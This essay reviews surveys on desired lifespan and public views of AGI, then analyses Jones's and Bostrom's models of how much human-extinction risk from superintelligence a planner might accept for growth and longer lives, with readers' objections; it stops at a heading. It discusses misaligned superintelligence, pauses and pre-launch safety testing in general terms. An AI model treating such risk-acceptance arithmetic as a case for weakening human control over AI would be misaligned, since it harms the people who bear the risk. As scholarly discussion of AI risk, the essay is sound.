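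The size of the effect is less certain. The same people answered for all three situations, so the contrast may have encouraged them to change their answers. A young mind in a decaying body is also an unusually grim alternative. When Donner and colleagues repeated the study with 1,500 people on Google Surveys, 74 percent wanted to reach 120 with guaranteed health and 57 percent without it, a gap of 17 points instead of about 45. The researchers also had a cause to promote, since their paper argues for more spending on ageing research. One of them, Joe Betts-LaCroix, later co-founded Retro Biosciences, the longevity company that Sam Altman funds.

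A new survey from Singapore shows that the promise of good health does not make people everywhere want much longer lives. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses door-to-door interviews with 2,003 adults in 2024. Asked how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever, about 65 percent chose an age between 60 and 90, and only 8 percent wanted more than 120 years.

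Culture may explain part of the difference. Rosenthal and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans and Germans wanted longer lives than people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* reports a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people, whose average desired lifespan was 77.1 years, several years below the country's life expectancy. The answer choices probably mattered too. Three of the four ages that Donner and colleagues offered were 120 or higher, which makes 120 seem like a moderate choice. In the Singapore survey, only two of the five choices were above 120, and none was "indefinitely".

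No poll has separately tested whether the option to die at any time affects people's answers. So many transhumanists asked for this option without prompting in Pellissier's comments that it probably matters. The polling company refused to let the blogger say that people could die at any time. The question used the milder phrase "change your mind" instead, and some respondents may not have realised that this meant choosing to die.

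The stated age probably matters less than it seems. An 88-year-old has an obvious reason to refuse to be 88 forever, and according to Slashdot, the oldest group would have chosen to stay at 42. But only 34 percent of the students would take the pill, even though the age they chose, 23, was close to their own. They must have had some other objection, perhaps that living forever came with no promise of health and no way to stop.

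The main results are these:

| Poll | People asked | Offer | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2,012 in the US | treatment to live to at least 120 | 38% |
| Barnett and Helphrey | 911 in the US | a pill to live forever at their current age | 24% to 34% |
| Donner and colleagues | 1,000 in the US | a youthful mind and body | 80% for 120 or more, 42% without limit |
| *My hobby* | not given, in the US | eternal health and youth, free to change their minds | 66% |
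| Rosenthal and colleagues | 2,003 in Singapore | the best of health forever | 8% for more than 120 |

Fears about society seem to matter less than people say. Like Pew's respondents, the blogger's worried about overpopulation and about the rich keeping the treatment for themselves. But their answers barely changed in a version of the question where both problems had been solved.

If the terms are good enough, Americans in general may want a very long life almost as often as the transhumanists did in 2012. The enthusiasts differ more from the public in how much uncertainty they will accept. Only 27 percent of the blogger's respondents wanted to be preserved after death, even assuming that doctors would revive them a few decades later. On LessWrong in 2023, a third had signed up for cryonics or said they would like to, although the typical member gave it only a 10 percent chance of working.

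### Whether the public wants AGI

The same blogger asked whether building superintelligent AI would be a good idea. Six percent thought it would, and 75 percent thought it a bad idea. On AI that improves itself, 12 percent were in favour and 69 percent against.

Larger and better-documented polls also show caution. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

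This caution predates the latest models. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov ran two surveys for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72 percent of voters in one survey of 1,001 people wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63 percent of the 1,118 people in the other survey said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

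Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked American adults in 2021 and 2023 how far they agreed with short statements about AGI. Respondents agreed that AGI was possible and, more weakly, that it should be built. The wording may have made their answers milder, since "AGI" can sound like a clever assistant, whereas "superintelligence" suggests something that could take over.

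If many people hoped that AI would save their own lives, older people should be in the greatest hurry for it. The polls conflict on this. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 91 percent of baby boomers wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of millennials, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. In the October 2026 poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. Older people may be less worried because they have more to gain from new medicine, or younger people may be more worried because they have more working years to lose to automation. The pollsters did not ask which reason applied.

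### Whether one wish drives the other

No published poll of the public appears to show whether people who want a much longer life are more likely to want AGI. The blogger asked about both, but did not publish how the answers overlapped. LessWrong's 2023 survey included questions about cryonics and when readers expected the singularity, but apparently none about whether they wanted anyone to bring it about. In an anonymous poll on the forum, however, readers had to trade the risk of extinction against their own survival.

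Separate polls can still show the minimum overlap between two views. If the blogger's figures describe the public accurately, 66 out of 100 Americans would choose to live forever and 75 think building superintelligence is a bad idea. Those numbers add up to 141, so at least 41 people must hold both views. For a large part of the public, then, wanting to live forever is not enough to make them want superintelligence.

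The figures don't show how many of the 6 people in 100 who do want it are also among the 66 who would live forever. It could be all 6 or none, so the wish for a longer life might explain all of their answers or none of them.

The 75 percent may not have considered the medical case. The blogger's question did not mention medicine, and even in the more recent of two polls only 35 percent thought that AI smarter than humans would ever be possible. People who have never connected AGI with ageing cannot want it for that reason. Pollsters could test whether the connection matters by telling a random half of their sample that AGI would probably let doctors stop ageing within ten years, then asking everyone whether companies should build it.

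The Singapore survey includes a similar comparison, with drugs in place of AI. Rosenthal and colleagues asked the same people how long they wanted to live and whether they would take medicines such as the diabetes drug metformin to improve their health. About a third were willing, but those who wanted longer lives were no more willing than the rest. Worry about chronic disease and belief that the drugs worked made much more difference. The interviewers described the drugs as a way to "optimize health" without mentioning longer life, so people who wanted to live longer might not have seen how the drugs would help.

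## Jones's model: how longer lives raise the risk a society accepts

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much risk a longer life could justify, though no poll shows whether wanting a longer life makes people keener on AGI. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone whether to use an advanced AI that would make people much richer but might kill them all. The planner adds up people's utility, a number for how good their lives are, and counts being dead as zero.

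### Growth against extinction

In the simpler of Jones's two models, the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Jones says he made up the 1 percent to illustrate the trade-off. A planner chooses how many years to run the AI. After 40 years, people would consume about 55 times as much as before (e^(0.10 × 40)). For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The risk of extinction over those 40 years is about one in three (1 − e^(−0.01 × 40)).

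To decide whether to run the AI for one more year, the planner needs to put a value on life. Jones starts with the value Americans place on a year of life, roughly $250,000, or about six times their average annual consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10 percent of a year's consumption, so the planner should switch it on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner should stop once it is worth ten, because the 1 percent risk then cancels the gain from growth. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the risk would equal a 12 percent loss from the start, and the planner should never switch it on.

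### Why unlimited wealth adds only limited utility

How soon the planner should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion, γ, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. In Jones's models γ is the same at every level of consumption, so doubling someone's consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ.

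Suppose someone's consumption keeps doubling. Each doubling brings twice as many extra dollars as the one before, but each of those dollars adds only 1/2^γ as much utility, so the doubling adds 2/2^γ times as much utility in total. If γ is 1, this fraction is 1, so every doubling adds the same amount and utility can rise without limit. If γ is 2, the fraction is 1/2. Counting the first doubling's gain as 1, the gains are then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never add up to more than 2. Utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1, because the fraction is then below 1.

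For γ = 2, Jones's formula for the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. An average American today has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise that by only a sixth, to 7.

The planner's decision depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1, the planner should run the AI for the full 40 years and accept a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. Most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are above 1.

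Extra money also matters more to the poor, so they have more reason to gamble on growth. A billionaire would gain almost nothing from growth but could still gain a great deal from extra years of life. Separately, Jones worries that the people who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024).

### The cutoff, with and without longer lives

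In Jones's second model, the planner either uses the AI permanently or never uses it, and the whole extinction risk, δ, comes at the moment of switching on. Call total utility without AI U₀ and total utility with a successful AI U₁. Extinction counts as zero, so using the AI is worth (1 − δ) × U₁ on average. The planner should use it if this is more than U₀. The two are equal at the cutoff, the highest risk worth taking:

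δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

If everyone faces a mortality hazard of m and consumption grows at a rate g, total utility for each person now alive, with γ = 2, is

U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

The 0.01 is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, after allowing for births. Without AI, Jones assumes growth of 2 percent and a mortality hazard of 1 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. U₀ is then 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, U₁ would be 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, and the cutoff would be 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If the AI also halved the mortality hazard, U₁ would be 466.7 − 8.7 = 458, and the cutoff would rise to 29 percent.

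The table shows the cutoffs in the working paper. In Jones's extreme version of the singularity, consumption becomes infinite at once.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

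In the lower two rows, longer lives raise the cutoff far more than wealth does. Moving from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption adds at most 2.2 percentage points, while halving mortality adds more than 20. This is because extra years do not lose value as extra dollars do. Apart from discounting, the hundred-and-fiftieth year of a healthy life is as good as the fiftieth. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the planner is weighing years gained against years lost. After discounting, halving mortality increases the years of life the planner counts by a third, which would justify a risk of about 25 percent even if the AI did nothing for growth.

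Jones told SIEPR that this jump, "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more", surprised him. He also cautioned that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

### Whether AI would deliver the extra years

Jones assumes a very large medical benefit. In his model, people face the same mortality hazard at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In reality, an adult's chance of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years. Medicines that halved this chance at every age would give a 68-year-old the risk of a 60-year-old and add about eight years to life. If the AI added eight years to Jones's 100, his formula with γ = 2 would give a cutoff of about 8 percent instead of 29. The high cutoffs therefore require an AI that slows ageing itself, which is much harder to count on than better treatment of disease.

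Jones also assumes that longer lives are certain if humanity survives. If there were only an even chance of longer lives, the cutoff would be about 19 percent, and if the chance were one in ten, it would be about 8 percent. He also assumes that people would never get longer lives without the AI. If ordinary research or narrower AI systems would have halved mortality anyway, the AI's only added benefit would be faster growth, and the cutoff would fall back to about 4 percent.

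### One person's death and everyone's

Jones treats the certain death of 10 percent of the population as equal to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies. The two are the same to someone who cares only about their own survival. But unlike extinction, the loss of 10 percent would leave more than seven billion people alive. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that treating it as worse could lower his cutoffs.

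The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that having children can partly or fully offset the risk of one's own death, depending on how much people care about their descendants, but cannot offset the risk of extinction. A parent who would die to save a child should therefore accept much less extinction risk than Jones's cutoffs allow.

### Future generations

The cutoffs in the table would be the same for a planner who took the person-affecting view, counting only people now alive, and discounted their future by 1 percent a year. On an impersonal view, the cutoffs are lower if the AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy a much longer future. When Jones lowered the discount rate so that distant generations counted for far more, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 fell from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. But if the AI also halved mortality, the same change raised the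 cutoff from 30 percent to 91 percent.

The 91 percent figure depends on a questionable assumption. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner accepts the risk largely for the sake of extra people. He gives a second example to show that permanent growth is not essential. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, twice as many are alive at any time, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for this. But doubling the number of births would justify the same risk, so this example also fails to show that long lives have any special value.

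A later version of Jones's model, in which the planner adds up whole lives from birth, gives a more moderate answer. The planner discounts later generations separately from how people discount their own future. According to *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post for effective altruists, the planner should accept a risk of up to 25 percent if AI doubled a life expectancy of 100 years and people discounted their own future by 1 percent a year.

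All these planners must either take the AI now or give up its benefits forever. Someone who cares about future generations could object that humanity might get longer lives by a safer route a century later, and that almost everyone who will ever live would still benefit.

### Waiting until the AI is safer

Jones agrees that delay may be the best choice while the risk is still falling, and says that his cutoffs apply once nobody can lower it further. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk. The *Extension for EAs* considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the cases it examines, the pause does slightly more harm than good, because growth arrives later. It does not count the people who would die during the pause, and including them would strengthen the case against pausing for such a small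 reduction in risk.

A pause could achieve much more if safety research works well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a laboratory that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops its AI at the usual pace, finishing at most a year late. In one scenario, this lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75 percent to 8 percent. With γ = 2 and mortality halved, Jones's planner would reject the 75 percent risk but accept the 8 percent risk. At Jones's mortality hazard, about 1 percent of people would die during a year's delay, a small loss compared with a 67-percentage-point fall in the risk. But Gan's scenario relies on forecasters' guesses about how productive safety research is, because nobody has measured it. Choosing the best launch date, rather than just whether to launch, requires a different model, such as Bostrom's.

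No single planner controls AI, either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger they create. In the model, if racing at full speed carried a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, ending the contest for commercial leadership would remove over 90 percent of the extra risk from racing rather than following a common speed rule. A company can therefore go faster than Jones's planner would allow, even if its staff have the same goals as the planner.

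### Growth without longer lives

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk can be much lower when growth is the only benefit. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) leave out longer lives and calculate the risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept for growth of 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, that risk is 45 percent if γ is 1, but only about 0.3 percent if γ is 1.5.

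The second figure is so low partly because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence. Under that assumption, people today already have more than 99 percent of the greatest possible utility, so more wealth can hardly improve their lives. In Jones's formula with the same γ, they have 75 percent. Jones's choice seems better supported because he bases it on how highly people value their own lives. But both versions imply that if γ is well above 1, wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction, and justifying a large risk requires another benefit, such as longer lives.

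### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the COVID pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

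In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Even with such poor returns, and with no value placed on future generations, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

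These numbers depend heavily on how well the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it.

The prospect of longer lives also strengthens the case for spending on safety. If a life after AI is worth $15 million instead of $10 million, partly because it lasts longer, the best level of safety spending in Jones's main example rises from 15.8 to 20.2 percent of GDP. Someone who expects AGI to add a century to their life could reasonably accept more risk to get it, but should also spend more on reducing that risk first.

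## Bostrom's model: when to launch superintelligence if only living people count

Jones's planner must either use the AI at once or give it up forever. Nick Bostrom has asked how much delay is worth accepting, and has given two very different answers depending on which people he counts.

Bostrom first counted everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though each year of delay in settling the universe means that a huge number of good lives are never lived. Suppose the settled universe could support people for a billion years. Arriving a year late would lose a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, enough to make up for a delay of about ten million years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on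 the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this essay as the intellectual foundation for giving extinction risk extraordinary weight.

Nobody alive today would survive a ten-million-year delay, and their deaths barely affect that calculation. In February 2026 Bostrom released *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, which counts only people alive today. On this person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it would kill eight billion people, and the loss of their possible descendants doesn't make it worse.

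Bostrom does not endorse, all things considered, the view that only living people count. He told readers of LessWrong that it might form part of a more plausible view, or have some weight in a "moral parliament", where votes are divided among several moral theories. He thought it worth working out what the view implies by itself. He had meant to analyse the impersonal view in the same paper, but left it for later work that he says may never get done.

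### Launching now or never

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately or give them many healthy years. The comparison fairly represents the danger of the illness, but a failed attempt at superintelligence would kill everyone, not just one patient.

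Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching at once or never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year. He uses 0.07 percent. If the chance of dying stays the same every year, the average remaining life is 1 divided by that chance, or about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). People would still die, for example in accidents, and about half would be dead within 1,000 years.

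If launching carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life. Launching raises life expectancy if this is more than 40 years:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent

If the risk is 97 percent, the remaining 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have.

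The limit hardly changes with the death rate. At 0.05 percent a year, people would live 2,000 years on average, and the limit would be 98 percent. The limit depends much more on whether superintelligence can stop ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If people lived to 150, as Amodei hopes, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left and the limit would be 67 percent. Medicines that halved the chance of dying at every age would add only about eight years, for a limit of 17 percent. Jones's cutoffs depend on the size of the medical benefit in much the same way.

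A more general formula allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly mortality hazard before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same doubling would raise the limit from 33 to 67 percent, so quality matters most when the gain in years is small. Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive, which rules out a future worse than death. One reader on LessWrong thought this a serious omission, because a few people who controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

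The 97 percent is a limit on the risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, might not kill everyone. He therefore thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100 percent. This would require the survivors to get very long lives too, which a machine with other aims would have no obvious reason to provide.

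### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of making the machine safer first. In his next model, Bostrom lets people choose the launch date. He assumes that launching today carries a risk P and that safety research lowers this risk at a relative rate r. A person deciding whether to wait another year can then compare the gain in safety with the loss from delay.

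The gain is a fall in risk of about rP. The loss comes from the chance m₀ of dying during the year. This matters only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P, so the expected loss is m₀(1 − P). The person also gets to live through the year of waiting. One year is a small fraction, m₁, of the 1/m₁ years they could expect after a successful launch. Waiting therefore pays as long as

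rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls continuously by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The formula gives 0.0243/0.130, so people should launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the average person would lose just as much by waiting. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

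Under the model's assumptions, 21 percent of people would die during those years. The wait is still worthwhile because it raises the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 to 64 percent.

The table shows the best launch point for other rates of progress. The waiting times come from Bostrom's own table and match the formula's results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
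|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

A reader who recalculated the original table found one mistake in it. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

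Very fast progress leads to an early launch because the risk is soon low. A risk that falls by 90 percent a year drops from 50 percent to 1 percent in about 20 months. Very slow progress also leads to an early launch, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, a year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point, while 1 person in 40 dies. Rates in between lead to the longest waits, but if the risk starts at 50 percent, no steady rate of progress would justify waiting more than ten years.

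Another reader complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would make the model favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. The objection is right about the choice between launching now and never launching. But in the timing formula, even an endless life would raise the best launch point only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because someone who could live forever has more to gain from a successful launch and so more reason to wait until it is likely to succeed.

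The value of m₀ is a bigger problem. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. This gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but puts too many deaths in the near future. In his model, more than 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, whereas about 62 million people, or 0.75 percent of the population, actually die each year. If m₀ is 0.75 percent instead of 2.5 percent, the formula gives a launch after about 20 years, at 6 percent risk. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, but still much longer than 9.4 years.

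### How much the extra years are worth

The calculations so far value a year of life in the 30th century as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at today's value, and 40 years are worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice the value of the life people already expect, instead of 35 times as much, and the limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97 to 44 percent.

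Bostrom also considers cases where life is better after launch and where each additional year of life adds less value than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. He therefore uses an estimate from health economics in which doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. A 50% chance of 1.67 is worth about 0.84, which is less than the 1 a person keeps by refusing the toss, so someone with these preferences would refuse.

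The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. The limits follow from the paper's formulas, and the waits are for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Limit if the choice is now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
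| Extra years also lose value as they add up | 61% | 8.4 years |

The waits vary much less than the limits. The 97 percent figure comes from the most extreme case, in which people don't discount the future, don't mind risking their lives, and cannot make the machine any safer.

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life is after launch. If it is no better than life now, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. However good life after launch might be, waiting would still be better if the risk were high enough. With 3 percent discounting and 10 percent progress, even if that life were infinitely good, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to 34 percent.

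Some of the longer waits in the paper make little practical sense. With 3 percent discounting and a 50 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the model's best wait is 142 years. Everyone the model is supposed to count would be dead by then, so this amounts to never launching.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People with different chances of dying should want different launch dates. The timing formula works for a single person if m₀ is that person's own chance of dying this year. With the risk falling by 10 percent a year and no discounting, a purely self-interested person should stop waiting at these points:

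| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | close to zero |
| American man of 43 | 0.4% | 3% |
| American man of 55 | 0.9% | 7% |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 19% |
| American man of 78 | 5% | 32% |

A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so in this model they lose nothing by waiting a year. The average person in the model has the death rate of an American man of about 70. One critic on LessWrong complained that the analysis is written from the viewpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family, and the complaint has some basis as far as the death rate goes.

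Many philosophers and economists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch because people who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. The younger populations of poor countries don't change this, because life expectancy there is so much lower that people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

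The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Some people feel that a full life lasts about 70 years and that later years add little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue late years mainly because of the illness and loneliness those years now bring. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. If people that ill value their remaining months so highly, they would presumably value healthy years even more.

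### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would develop AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The advice comes from a model in which the pace of safety research changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress at that point, which soon slows down.

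In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives, when it is 39 percent. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next year, reaching 20 percent. After that, it falls by 5 percent a year again. The best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate returns to 5 percent.

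Bostrom then lets people also choose how fast to reach AGI. In this scenario, they should skip the five years before AGI if they can, and launch 1.3 years from now at a risk of 26 percent instead of 6.3 years from now at a risk of 20 percent.

Launching five years sooner at an extra 6 percentage points of risk seems to kill more people now alive than it saves. At present death rates, about 4 percent of them would die in five years, whereas the extra risk would kill 6 percent on average. The model favours an earlier launch partly because it uses a higher death rate, 2.5 percent a year, and partly because it treats people as impatient for a life twice as good.

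The burst of progress is also an assumption, since nobody has had an AGI to study. Bostrom chose its size and length to illustrate the idea. If having the real system helped much less than he expects, there would be little reason to hurry to build it.

Tests could help people decide when to end the pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, but researchers test the system each time their work lowers the risk by a fifth. The tests are crude, and a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even so, in the scenario where AGI is five years away, they reduce the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. People launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures, so the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years. Bostrom concludes that people should plan how to respond to evidence instead of fixing a date, and that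 the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Someone would also have to be willing to pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, less than the 1.3 years his scenario calls for. A government moratorium, or an international ban like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, could last longer, but he worries that either might push the work into secret military projects or become permanent. He lists 14 such dangers and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

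A critic on LessWrong replied that most of the 14 dangers involve pauses that fail, and that a serious agreement would also cover computer chips and new algorithms. Some of the dangers, such as an enforcement system that becomes oppressive, could also come from a pause that works.

Companies can race to AGI without anyone's agreement, but pausing there for a year or more would require them to trust their rivals. If they followed only Bostrom's advice to be swift, the outcome could be much worse than he intends. In his scenario, launching in five years without a pause would carry a 39 percent risk, compared with 50 percent for launching today.

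### Killing 97 percent so that 3 percent can live for centuries

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. A LessWrong reader thought this undermined the argument. If the two are interchangeable, the arithmetic that favours a 97 percent risk of extinction also favours killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years, since life expectancy is 42 years in both cases. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. The reader added that the gamble on extinction is even worse, because the 3 percent who survived the killing could at least have children and rebuild.

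Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable", because the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. The model ignores how the years are divided among people. Even if a fair lottery chose the survivors, many people would object to a world in which a few live for centuries and the rest are dead. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress.

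His point about unequal lives is a good reason to reject the killing, but it doesn't make the gamble on extinction more attractive. The distinction between killing and allowing is also doubtful here, because a company that launched a machine it believed would probably kill everybody would be doing more than letting technology progress.

The objection applies to the later models too, though with smaller numbers. The same reader calculated that with a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. Waiting about 50 years would bring the risk down to 4 percent, but the longer wait comes out worse in the model because most people now alive would have died by then.

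### Children and the survival of humanity

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides years of good life, people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He argued that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides on the operation without asking what the patient wants.

Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks could inform it. Concern for children and grandchildren is a reason to launch later, but concern for parents and grandparents is a reason to launch sooner, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He agreed that many people want humanity to survive, but said this belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

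Concern for parents may well offset concern for children, but nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to survive, and even a weak wish can make the wait much longer. One reader adjusted the timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a purely selfish person would wait eight months and could expect to live about 1,120 years. The less selfish person would wait 11 years and could still expect to live about 1,000. The longer wait would cut the risk from 19 percent to 6 percent.

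The people discussing the paper disagreed about how strong this wish is. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in plain terms. Bostrom thought governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He is probably right, but someone can care much less about future people than about their own family and still give up a tenth of a 1,000-year life for those future people.

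### Longer lives without superintelligence

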